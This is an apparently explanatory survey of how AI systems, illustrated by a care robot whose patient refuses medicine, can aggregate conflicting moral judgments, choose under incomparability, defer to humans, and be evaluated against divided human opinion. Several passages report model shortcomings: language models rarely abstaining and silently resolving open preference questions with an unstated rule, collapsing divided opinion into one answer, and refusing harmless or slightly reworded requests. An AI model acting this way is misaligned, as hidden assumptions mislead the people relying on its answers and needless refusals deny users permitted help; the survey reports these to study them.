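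The consequentialist verdicts in the drone's rows depend on the assumption that human lives rank above goods. Without it, the model can't compare the two outcomes, and both verdicts become "undetermined". If the designer treats "undetermined" as no objection and uses the first test of proportion, continuing to the launcher passes all three frameworks. The drone then lets the civilians come to harm because one framework couldn't assess the harm. A robot should report an undetermined verdict separately, so that whoever relies on the answer can see that the decision didn't pass every framework.

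### Voting when people disagree

Combining people's rankings raises many of the same problems as combining those of moral theories, though each person usually counts equally. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) study voting rules for a machine that learns from people's moral choices. In the scheme they build on, people compare pairs of options, and a program learns a model of each person's preferences. The program then merges these models into one, which a voting rule uses to decide new cases.

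They compare two criteria for when one option is collectively better than another. Under the majority criterion, C beats D if at least as many people prefer C to D as prefer D to C. Under the position criterion, C beats D if at least as many people rank C first as rank D first, at least as many rank C in their top two, and so on down the list. The two criteria can pick different winners, as one of their examples shows. We can restate it with eleven nurses and three of the robot's options.

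| Number of nurses | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C | D | B |
| 2 | D | C | B |
| 3 | D | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | D |

C beats both B and D by six votes to five, so C wins by pairwise majority. But five nurses rank D first, compared with four for C, and nine put D in their top two, compared with eight for C. D therefore wins under every positional rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place, including the Borda count.

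Majorities are known to produce cycles. If one nurse ranks the options B, C, D, another C, D, B and a third D, B, C, then B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each by two to one. Fioravanti and colleagues show that, because of such cycles, seven established rules can select an option and leave out another that beats or ties with it. Comparing options by their positions in the rankings never produces a cycle, but it can leave two options unranked, and the winner can depend on an option that loses. Without B on the eleven nurses' list, C beats D by six to five under Borda too.

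Fioravanti and colleagues show that these conflicts disappear under a common type of preference model. Suppose each person's liking for an option varies at random around an average, independently of the other options and with the same spread for each. Both ideas then rank the options by their averages, and a large family of voting rules picks the option with the highest average. The choice is also stable, in that removing a losing option doesn't change the winner.

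This makes the designer's work easier, since the choice of rule hardly matters, but the agreement comes from the model and not from the voters. No model of this type can reproduce the eleven nurses' rankings, because majority and positional rules always agree within it. If real nurses were split like this, fitting the model would hide the split before any vote. Fioravanti and colleagues note that the assumption excludes some patterns of preference. A designer should therefore check how well the model fits the original answers before relying on the rules' agreement.

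### Averaging answers that depend on one another

People sometimes grade the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. Suppose the ward's rule is to call the nurse at once if and only if the medicine is urgent and the patient is confused. One nurse thinks both are true, another thinks only that the medicine is urgent, and a third thinks only that the patient is confused. Each nurse's views are consistent with the rule, but the majority views are not, because two of the three nurses think the medicine is urgent, two think the patient is confused, and two conclude that the robot should not call.

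This problem belongs to the theory of judgment aggregation, which combines answers to logically linked questions. Fioravanti and colleagues' voting rules don't address it, because they treat each option as a separate item. *Fuzzy-logic-based Judgment Aggregation* (Uhl, 2023) illustrates the problem with three judges who must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. The judges can vote on the first two questions and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly, and the results may conflict.

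One might hope that degrees would solve this, since they record how close each person came to the opposite answer. The nurses could grade each claim from 0 to 1, and the degree of "both" would be the lower of the two degrees, as in the Kleene–Zadeh logic that Uhl uses.

| | Medicine is urgent | Patient is confused | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Nurse 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
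| Nurse 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

The first two averages imply a value of 0.53 for "both", but its own average is 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.5, the group again accepts the two premises and rejects the conclusion.

The inconsistency arises because the nurses disagree about which premise is weaker. Nurses 1 and 2 give the urgency of the medicine the lower grade, while nurse 3 gives the patient's confusion the lower grade. The average for "both" includes the low grades from both columns, so it falls below the average of either column. Uhl proves that this happens whenever two people rank linked claims in opposite orders, however many other people take part and whatever grades they give.

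Averaging is consistent, however, if everyone puts the basic claims in the same order and any "not" applies to a whole statement rather than to part of one. For example, if nurse 3 had graded the urgency at 0.6, "urgent" and "both" would have had the same grades in every row and so the same average. Requiring the same order is demanding, because the condition isn't met if one nurse worries more about the medicine and another more about the patient's state of mind.

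### How much consistency to demand

In *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, Duddy and Piggins (2013) locate the boundary between possible and impossible aggregation. They require less than Uhl does. The premises don't have to fix a conclusion's exact degree, but they set a lower limit on it, which is calculated from their own degrees by a function called a triangular norm. The minimum is one such function, and using it in the nurses' case gives a lower limit of 0.53 for "both".

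Duddy and Piggins show that, under standard assumptions, a group can respect the floor without giving anyone a veto exactly when the triangular norm has a zero divisor, meaning that two degrees above 0 can combine to give 0. The minimum has no zero divisor, because the lower of two positive numbers is positive. Averaging gives nobody a veto, so it must sometimes violate the minimum's floor, as it does in the table.

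The Łukasiewicz norm, max(0, x + y − 1), has zero divisors, because 0.5 and 0.5 combine to give 0. It sets the minimum grade for "both" at 0.53 + 0.77 − 1 = 0.30, and the nurses' average of 0.43 is above it. The average cannot fall below this minimum, because each nurse's grade for "both" is at least the sum of that nurse's other two grades minus 1, and averaging preserves the inequality.

The drawback is a weaker link between premises and conclusion. If a decision required ten conditions and the group graded each one at 0.9, the lowest grade allowed for the conclusion would be 0, so the group could accept all ten conditions almost fully and still reject the conclusion outright. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the grades measure. It is right for credences, since ten likely claims may well not all be true. *Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits, 2025) explains that a separate field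 called opinion pooling combines credences, typically with weighted averages. The probability that the medicine is urgent and the patient confused can be anything from 0.30 to 0.53, so 0.43 is coherent. The same table is therefore consistent if the nurses were reporting how sure they are, but inconsistent if they were grading how far each claim is true.

Using a logic adapted from Dellunde and Godo's, Fermüller argues in *Judgment Aggregation with Fuzzy Deontic Logics* that groups also have more ways to reach a consistent result when the statements they grade are about what ought to be the case.

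### Medians and the nearest consistent answer

Fermüller and Uhl (2025), in *Some Consistency Results for Many-Valued Judgment Aggregation*, extend the positive results. They show that averaging is consistent for certain sets of questions in either Kleene–Zadeh or Łukasiewicz logic, and that a wider class of rules works in Kleene–Zadeh and Gödel logic. They also introduce a median rule that can be consistent in any many-valued logic.

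The median rule relies on people being ordered along a single dimension, a condition that the philosopher Christian List first used for yes-or-no judgments. The three nurses meet this condition because, going down the table, the grades for "urgent" and "both" rise while those for "confused" fall. Nurse 2 is in the middle of every column, so the medians of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 are nurse 2's own grades, which are consistent. Averaging fails on the same table, so the two rules succeed under different conditions.

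The median can also give the group inconsistent grades. If nurse 3 graded the patient's confusion at 0.3 instead of 0.6, that nurse's grade for "both" would also drop to 0.3. The grades for "both" would then be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which no longer rise steadily from nurse 1 to nurse 3. The medians would be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, which are again inconsistent.

Medians also limit the influence of extreme answers. Smits lets people answer with a range, which suits a nurse who is unsure of the exact figure. Suppose three nurses say that the robot may wait 10 to 30 minutes, 20 to 30 minutes and 0 to 60 minutes before reporting a missed dose. Taking the medians of the lower and upper limits gives 10 to 30 minutes. Averaging the limits gives 10 to 40 minutes, because the third nurse's upper limit of 60 raises the average.

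When neither rule gives a consistent result, the group can look for the consistent set of grades closest to those its members gave. Thölke and Fermüller (2026), in *Comparing Methods for Distance-based Many-valued Judgment Aggregation*, extend this approach from yes-or-no judgments to graded ones, and compare median-based with average-based methods under several distance measures.

The choice of distance measure changes the result for the nurses' table. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the group's grades and each nurse's, the medians are the closest grades. They are already consistent, so the result is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. If we square the differences before adding them, the averages are closest, but they are inconsistent. The nearest consistent grades are about 0.48, 0.77 and 0.48, where 0.48 is the midpoint between the averages of 0.53 for "urgent" and 0.43 for "both".

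The ward could also ignore the nurses' grades for "both" and calculate one from the averaged grades for the premises, which gives 0.53. If the robot calls only when the grade for "both" exceeds 0.5, this is the one method under which it calls. The ward should therefore choose the method before it sees the grades, and the robot should report the grades for the premises along with its decision.

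## Turning grades into a decision

The care robot has to choose one action even if the nurses disagree about the grades, so it needs a decision rule that turns grades into an action. With equal weights, option C (remind, then report) totals 2, D (call now) 1, B (remind, then accept) 0, A (accept and record) −1 and E (accept without a record) −2. Depending on the rule, common decision rules applied to the scores behind these totals allow between one and four of the options.

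| Rule | Options allowed |
|---|---|
| Choose the best | C |
| Choose anything that totals at least 0 | C, D, B |
| Choose anything within 1 point of the best | C, D |
| Choose anything that nothing beats, comparing totals | C |
| Choose anything that nothing beats, comparing by dominance | A, B, C, D |

Choosing the best-scoring option ignores the size of its lead. C would still win if D had 1.99, even though rewording the question that produced the scores could erase a lead of 0.01. Allowing every option within a set margin of the best score avoids this problem. A sensible margin is at least as wide as the score changes that rewording causes.

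Choosing the first option that clears a fixed threshold is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. It saves time when the robot has to find or evaluate options one by one. But if the robot works through the list alphabetically with a threshold of 0, it stops at B and never looks at C, which is two points better. That is hard to defend when looking at C takes no effort. A threshold makes more sense for listing acceptable options for the patient to choose from.

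A threshold can also apply to a single criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes James Griffin's idea of "discontinuity", where once we have enough of one value, any amount of another outranks any further amount of the first. If a harm score of +1 is enough, C and D qualify, and C ranks first because it scores higher on autonomy.

Choosing any unbeaten option differs from choosing the best only when some pairs are unranked. Dominance ranks A above E and nothing else, so four of the five options are unbeaten. Peterson also describes a stricter rule, on which an act is wrong unless it is determinately at least as good as every alternative. No option passes that test under dominance, so all five are wrong. The designer has to decide whether an unranked pair counts for or against an option.

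### When every option is bad

Suppose the ward is so short of staff that every total falls by 3, to −1 for C, −2 for D, −3 for B, −4 for A and −5 for E. Every rule that compares the options with each other gives the same answer as before, so the nurse gets no warning that C has become a bad option. The threshold of 0 now rules out every option, which is a useful warning but doesn't help the nurse choose what to do for the patient, who is still waiting.

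The robot can combine the two by choosing the best option and reporting separately whether that option clears the threshold. If every total rises by 3 on a good night, the threshold allows all five options, including E, which A still dominates. The robot should therefore remove dominated options before applying any threshold.

On Peterson's gradualist view, all the robot's options are somewhat wrong even on a normal night. Peterson asks what a "morally conscientious agent" should do in that position. Such an agent has only moral motives and always takes the best means to acting morally, so it seems the agent should choose the act with the highest degree of rightness. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, that act is the 50–49 split, which is right to degree 0.99.

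But if the agent always takes the act with the highest degree, a binary theorist can give the same advice by calling that act right and the others wrong. This is awkward for Peterson, who dismisses the binary theorist's remarks about partial considerations as pointless if they don't affect what the agent does. A gradualist could reply that the degree matters afterwards. If C is only mostly right, the ward owes the patient an explanation for telling the nurse.

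Another possible rule, which does change behaviour, is to choose at random, giving each act a chance in proportion to its degree of rightness. Each value would then sometimes prevail over many nights. Suppose we rescale the robot's criteria to run from 0 to 1 and average them to get the degrees, which are 0.75 for C, 0.67 for D, 0.56 for B, 0.44 for A and 0.33 for E. The robot would choose C on only 27% of nights and the dominated E on 12%. The average degree of rightness would be 0.59, compared with 0.75 for always choosing C. Leaving E out of the lottery raises the average only to 0.63. The patient does not seem to gain anything from choosing at random.

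### Ties and small improvements

A nurse who can't choose between A and D may think that they are equally good or that they can't be ranked against each other. A small improvement to one option can help show which. If two options are exactly equal, slightly improving one must make it better than the other. Suppose that in A the robot also leaves a glass of water within the patient's reach. If the nurse agrees that this improves A but still can't say that A is better than D, then the two were not tied. A program that returns "underdetermined" for both ties and conflicts could use this test to separate them.

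The test comes from an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang, who asks in *The Possibility of Parity* whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out the steps. Neither seems more creative than the other. A slightly improved Mozart would be more creative than the real one but still not more creative than Michelangelo. So the real Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative either.

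Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not incomparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with Talentlessi, a very bad composer who is comparable to Michelangelo because he is plainly less creative. A series of tiny improvements would bring Talentlessi up to Mozart's level. If no tiny improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The weakness of this argument is that similar reasoning seems to prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove, one at a time.

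Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test doesn't even establish incomparability, because "better than" may be vague in such cases. Another possible explanation is that one option is better and we don't know which. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, denies that such ignorance explains the cases at issue. In a hospital, though, ignorance is the first explanation to rule out, since the robot can look up what the medicine is for.

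Tossing a coin suits a tie, because neither result is worse and the toss is fair. It is more doubtful when the options are incomparable or on a par. If the coin picks D, the robot overrides the patient's refusal, and the toss is a poor reason to give the patient. A defender of the coin can say that the reasons have run out and that chance is at least impartial. But options on a par are still comparable, and a justified choice may be possible without a coin. For example, the ward could commit to a policy of putting the patient's wishes first in such cases.

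People sometimes toss coins between unequal options. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney in each of 15 cases. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could also answer "flip a coin", which they did 30% of the time. The group that had to choose gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patients. If the coin-flippers were indifferent, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should give about the same figure for the second group, but it gives 77%. Ignoring the flips gives 89%.

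Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that the coin-flippers would have favoured the more popular patient by about 71 to 29 if forced to choose. Many of them apparently leaned one way but didn't want to decide. A designer who recorded their answers as ties would lose that information.

### Swapping one option for another

Incomparability causes further trouble when the robot can switch plans. Suppose it compares options only by dominance and may switch to any option that its current plan does not dominate.

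1. The robot plans to accept the refusal and record it (A).
2. It considers calling the nurse now (D). Neither option dominates the other, so it switches.
3. It considers accepting the refusal without a record (E). Neither D nor E dominates the other, so it switches again.

Every switch was allowed, yet the robot ended up with E, which is worse than its original plan. If it tossed a fair coin at each permitted switch, this would happen on one night in four. Philosophers call this pattern a money pump, because somebody could charge the agent a small fee for every switch. Some think an agent can go through such a sequence without being irrational, but even if they are right, the patient's missed dose still goes unrecorded.

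The robot could switch only when the new option beats the current one, so it would stay with A. But this gives the default plan a large advantage, since a robot that started with D would stay with D. Alternatively, the robot could remember the options it has given up and refuse any new option that is dominated by one of them, as long as the earlier option is still available. It could then move from A to D but not on to E. Third, the robot could compare complete plans at the start, remove the dominated ones, pick one of the rest and keep to it unless the facts change.

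Ranking by totals also prevents the problem, because the robot would never move from D (1) to E (−2). But this requires treating the totals as real comparisons between harm and autonomy, and someone who calls the options incomparable denies that they are.

### When to ask a person

The robot could also leave the decision to somebody else. McElfresh and colleagues model reasons for human indecision that suggest three triggers for asking for help. In one model, people are indecisive when two options are too close. A robot that asked for help whenever the top two totals were less than 1.5 points apart would ask about C and D. In another, people are indecisive when both options are bad, which corresponds to no option clearing the threshold. In a third, people are indecisive unless one option is better in every respect, so a robot using this trigger would ask about almost every real dilemma.

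Abstaining still has consequences for the patient. If the robot halts and tells nobody, the patient misses the dose and there is no record, which is option E. If it immediately calls the nurse for a decision, it has chosen option D and overridden the patient. Option C also defers to the nurse, but only after giving the patient half an hour to reconsider. The designer should therefore list each way of deferring and score it like any other option.

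Deferring to a person is worthwhile if they are enough better at deciding to justify the interruption. Suppose that in a certain kind of case the robot chooses wrongly 30% of the time and the nurse 10%, and that a wrong choice loses 2 points and an interruption loses 0.3. Asking her then prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, which is more than the interruption loses, so the robot should ask. If a wrong choice loses only 1 point, asking prevents a loss of only 0.2, and the robot should decide for itself. Frequent requests may also make the nurse less careful, so her error rate is unlikely to stay at 10% if every robot on the ward asks about everything.

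### Models that fill in the missing preference

None of this works unless the system notices when a question is open. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of 50 items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. In the hard cases, neither bundle was at least as good item by item, so the ranking did not settle the answer.

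The models rarely abstained, doing so in 0% to 17% of answers depending on the model. Most of the other answers picked the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, and 70% to 100% of all answers did this without stating it as an assumption. The models also picked one highly ranked item over about 20 lower ones. This is the lexicographic rule, a legitimate way to settle a conflict if somebody has chosen it. But a hospital that asked a model which option a patient would prefer could get an answer based on this rule without knowing it.

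Letting models answer that they can't decide can make them less accurate on questions that have a definite answer. In a related task, the models received a list of statements such as "a is preferred to b" and had to say whether one item ranked above another. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" made them almost perfect on pairs whose order the list didn't determine, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to 33%. Letting models write and run code didn't help with undetermined bundles, because they wrote their assumption into the program.

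These were formal puzzles rather than moral choices. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Hosseini and colleagues report a related failure in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. Models rarely abstained, even when the researchers replaced the coin flip with answers such as "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information".

Training on human answers made models undecided more often, but it was much less successful at teaching them which cases to be undecided about. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips, and the models began to choose the coin too. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A target for the overall rate of abstention would not reveal this mismatch. On a ward, a robot that asks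 about the wrong cases is worse than one that never asks, because it interrupts the nurse and still makes the risky decisions alone.

### Partial help instead of refusal

Chatbots face the same choice between acting and abstaining when a request might be dangerous. For years, they were usually trained either to comply or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced this binary choice with a graded reply in GPT-5.

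OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework composition from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same facts. OpenAI's new training teaches the model to aim for a safe answer instead of guessing the user's intent. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

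During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better replies, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A seriously unsafe reply (s = 0) earns no reward, however helpful it is. Above s = 0, the formula lets greater helpfulness offset lower safety. A fully helpful reply with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.7) earns 0.7, while a perfectly safe but only partly helpful one (h = 0.6, s = 1) earns 0.6. This fits poorly with the stated aim of being as helpful as possible while adhering strictly to the safety policy. A designer who wanted a strict limit could set the reward to zero below some minimum value of s.

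Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe-completions, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Share of replies judged safe | Share of prompts where judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
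| Controlled: safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The controlled pair is better evidence for the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. The controlled pair shows a large gain in helpfulness and little change in safety. The automatic grading agreed overall, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help.

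Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A yes-or-no safety measure would not have shown this improvement.

Safe-completions have since become part of OpenAI's normal practice. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists categories of instruction that call for "refusal or safe completion". Outside OpenAI, *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests the model refuses, but steers it towards explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives.

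OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate as its main measure on difficult prompts. This rate reflects only whether a reply breaks the policy, so a bare refusal and a careful partial answer both count as successes. The card tracks needless refusals of harmless requests separately, and reports that Astra improved on both measures over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for under-18s, and can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

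## Testing whether graded answers are good

Testing a graded answer requires a standard to compare it with and a measure of how far the answer is from that standard. The evaluator chooses both, and changing either can change which of two systems looks better.

### What to compare the answers with

One standard is expert consensus, which the Andersons used in their Ethical Turing Test. Experts know the arguments and have usually thought about a case for longer than survey participants. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of crowd workers is more reliable than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column. But experts often disagree about hard cases, where graded answers are most useful.

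Disagreement also limits how well any system can score. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled 100 everyday dilemmas. They almost always agreed about what would be best for a particular person in the story (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed much less about which action was preferable (a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36), and any two of them gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time. A model that matched one annotator's answers 67% of the time would therefore agree with that annotator about as often as another person did.

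Comparing a model's answers with shares of public opinion can show whether the model reflects what a population thinks, but the population may be wrong. If most people approve of a practice that wrongs a minority, a model that copies their views gets a perfect score. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) recommends that AI systems report both how divided a group is and which side seems more certain, without treating either as a sign of moral correctness.

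A stated theory gives definite answers to check a model against. If the hospital adopts the theory that only preventing harm matters, D (call the nurse now) must rank first, and a model that puts C first has misapplied the theory. This tests whether the model can follow the theory, but not whether the hospital should have adopted it.

Testing a model for internal coherence doesn't require knowing the right answers. If a model prefers B to C, C to D and D to B, its preferences contain an error. But coherence doesn't show that the answers are good, because a model that always ranked the dominated option E first would also be coherent.

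### Two models and a divided public

Suppose 100 people choose among the care robot's first four options, and we compare their answers with those of two models.

| | A. Accept and record | B. Remind, then accept | C. Remind, then report | D. Call now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Model X | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model Z | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

X names the most popular option and Z does not. Yet Z is closer to the people's distribution by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

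- X: (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5
- Z: (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3

The distance between a model's answers and people's answers is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two to match. Other measures suit other answer spaces, and the measures rank models differently.

| Measure | Suits | X | Z | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: is the top option the same? | A single choice | Yes | No | X |
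| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b, 1 is best) | A ranking | 0.77 | 0.40 | X |
| Total variation distance (0 is best) | Unordered options | 0.5 | 0.3 | Z |
| Earth mover's distance (0 is best) | Ordered grades | 0.6 | 0.3 | Z |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Probabilities | 1.00 | 0.84 | Z |
| Coverage of options with at least 10% support | A set of options | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Z |

Rank correlation compares how the model and the people order each pair of options. Earth mover's distance multiplies each share that has to move by the number of places it moves, which matters here because the options run from the least intervention to the most. If Z had put its surplus 30% on A instead of D, its total variation distance would still be 0.3, but its earth mover's distance would double to 0.6. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure for answers on a ten-point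 scale because it takes their order into account. The measure also treats every step as equally long, which an ordinal scale does not establish.

The Brier score treats the model's shares as a forecast of what one randomly chosen person will answer. It adds up the squared errors across the options, counting the person's answer as 1 and every other option as 0. The score is proper, meaning no forecast does better on average than the true shares. A perfect copy of the people's distribution would average 0.66, which is lower, and therefore better, than either model's score.

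Testing models by how often they match individual answers favours those that conceal disagreement, so it is not a proper test. If people split 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% across four answers, a model that always gives the most common answer agrees with a random person 50% of the time. A model that draws its answers from the true shares agrees only 34% of the time (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2²). *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses the term "majority-default collapse" for a model concentrating on one answer although many people support others. In its two test sets, 56.8% and 41.8% of the items had no clear majority.

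Set coverage ignores the share of people who hold each view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes matching how often people hold each view from representing a range of views that people find defensible. The second aim suits a chatbot laying out the considerations for a family, who may not care whether 10% or 20% of the public would accept the refusal. But a model can get full coverage by listing every option, including E, so a test should also count the unsupported options the model lists.

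X is the better guide to what people want when the robot has to act, because Z's highest-scoring option overrides the patient, and only 20 people in 100 would choose it. But X is no help to a hospital that wants to know how people would react to a policy of always reporting, because it does not show the 30 people who would accept the refusal without telling the nurse. Z's figure for that group is exactly right.

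Neither result makes C the right choice. Suppose the 100 people didn't know that a half-hour delay is dangerous with this medicine. A model that accounted for the danger and assigned all its probability to D might give the best advice, even though its total variation distance from their answers would be 0.8.

### From labels to shares of opinion

Early datasets mostly used single labels. ETHICS, from 2020, asked models to predict ordinary moral judgments, mainly through yes-or-no questions such as whether an act was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an early attempt to treat machine morality as a prediction problem. Scruples, from the same period, kept the split votes on real disputes from an online forum, so models could be tested on whether they predicted how divided people were. The Delphi project trained a model on 1.75 million judgments, mostly from educated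 American crowd workers. Delphi could answer in free text, but to score it, its researchers reduced its answers to classes such as good, neutral and bad, so "it's rude" and "it's monstrous" would count as the same answer.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also uses shares of opinion, based on about 32 human judgments of each of 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit. The researchers had a language model rewrite the posts to disguise them, and kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum.

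The average gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for Claude and 0.22 for a panel that pooled several models. The gap was small where people nearly all agreed, but where they split evenly it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, equivalent to a model answering 84 to 16 on a question that divides people 50 to 50. Sampling error accounts for only a minor part of this gap, since two groups of 32 drawn from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average. *Who Gets the Kidney?* also found that models were close to people in clear allocation cases and far from them in contested ones.

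A small gap on the split dilemmas wouldn't prove much by itself, since a model that chose at random would also do well on them, though it would do very badly on the clear ones.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared several ways of using four language models to predict how people's moral judgments are distributed. They collected ratings of 144 short scenarios, from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral), from 727 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. In one method, they asked a model for its own rating 500 times and treated the answers as if they came from 500 people. In others, they asked the model to estimate the share of people who would give each rating, or the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings.

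Repeating the question 500 times was consistently among the worst methods, and asking directly was generally better. The best form of the direct question varied. GPT-5 did well when asked to state the shares, but Qwen3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better when asked for means and standard deviations. In a survey about family life covering 32 countries, asking directly again worked better than repeating the question for both models tested.

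So a model may correctly predict that people are divided and still give a one-sided answer every time it gives its own judgment. For the care robot, "how acceptable is C?" and "what share of nurses would accept C?" are different questions, and the designer should store their answers separately. The model's confidence can't substitute for either answer. GPT-5's confidence was lower on scenarios where people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44 with the spread of their ratings), but it was almost unrelated to the size of the model's errors (−0.02).

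Dillion and colleagues' results also show that correlation alone is not enough to test a model's ratings, because a model can order the scenarios almost perfectly and still rate them too high or too low. GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with the human averages, at the top of the range for the four models, but their mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the situations. The models rated good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the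 human averages had 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair, because averaging 940 whole numbers produces many values that no single rater could give.

### Scoring the reasoning

Several verdicts may be defensible in a hard case, so another approach is to grade the reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. An AI system advises a person in about 59% of the dilemmas and has to act itself in the rest. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed each list of criteria.

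A list for the care robot might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that missing the dose may be dangerous | +3 |
| Considers the patient's right to refuse | +3 |
| Asks why the patient is refusing | +2 |
| Sets a limit on the delay | +1 |
| Suggests hiding the tablet in food | −3 |

The intended score is the total absolute weight of the good criteria an answer meets and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total absolute weight of all the criteria. An answer that covers everything except the reason for the refusal, and doesn't suggest hiding the tablet, gets 10 out of 12, or 83%. A blank answer gets 3 out of 12 because it suggests nothing bad. Negative criteria are rarer in the real lists, where a blank answer would get about 10%.

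A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. On a sample that two experts also graded, its F1 score (which penalizes both missed and wrongly credited criteria) was at least 76% for every model and type of dilemma checked, which is usable but far from perfect.

The researchers graded the written reasoning of 14 models, or summaries of it where companies hide the original. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Their scores barely correlated with their performance in mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

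To check that the lists don't favour one verdict, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference. The scores also provide a rough human benchmark, but the printed formula makes them hard to interpret. It counts an unmet criterion as −1 instead of 0, so a score of 0.53 would mean that the experts met criteria making up about 77% of the total weight. If the scores actually run from 0 to 1, the experts met 53%, about the same as the models.

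In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test understates what models can do. They asked models to write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had. Claude Opus 4.6's lists contained 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists, whereas its ordinary answers scored 70.9% on the same cases. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 86.2% and 53.5%. A model that leaves a consideration out of its answer may therefore still be aware of it.

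They also found that 44% of the 11,450 human criteria they checked broke MoReBench's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. Some criteria combined several demands. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that the original scores depended heavily on wording, but weaker evidence that the models reason well, because language models did the rewriting and the new test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores 89.0 on it, while Claude Sonnet 4 scores 84.2. Many of the considerations may also be generic, such as "considers everyone affected". Zhu and Lazar could check this by comparing a model's list for one dilemma with the human list for a different one. If the overlap stayed high, the first result would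 be much weaker evidence. They acknowledge that their method doesn't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning.

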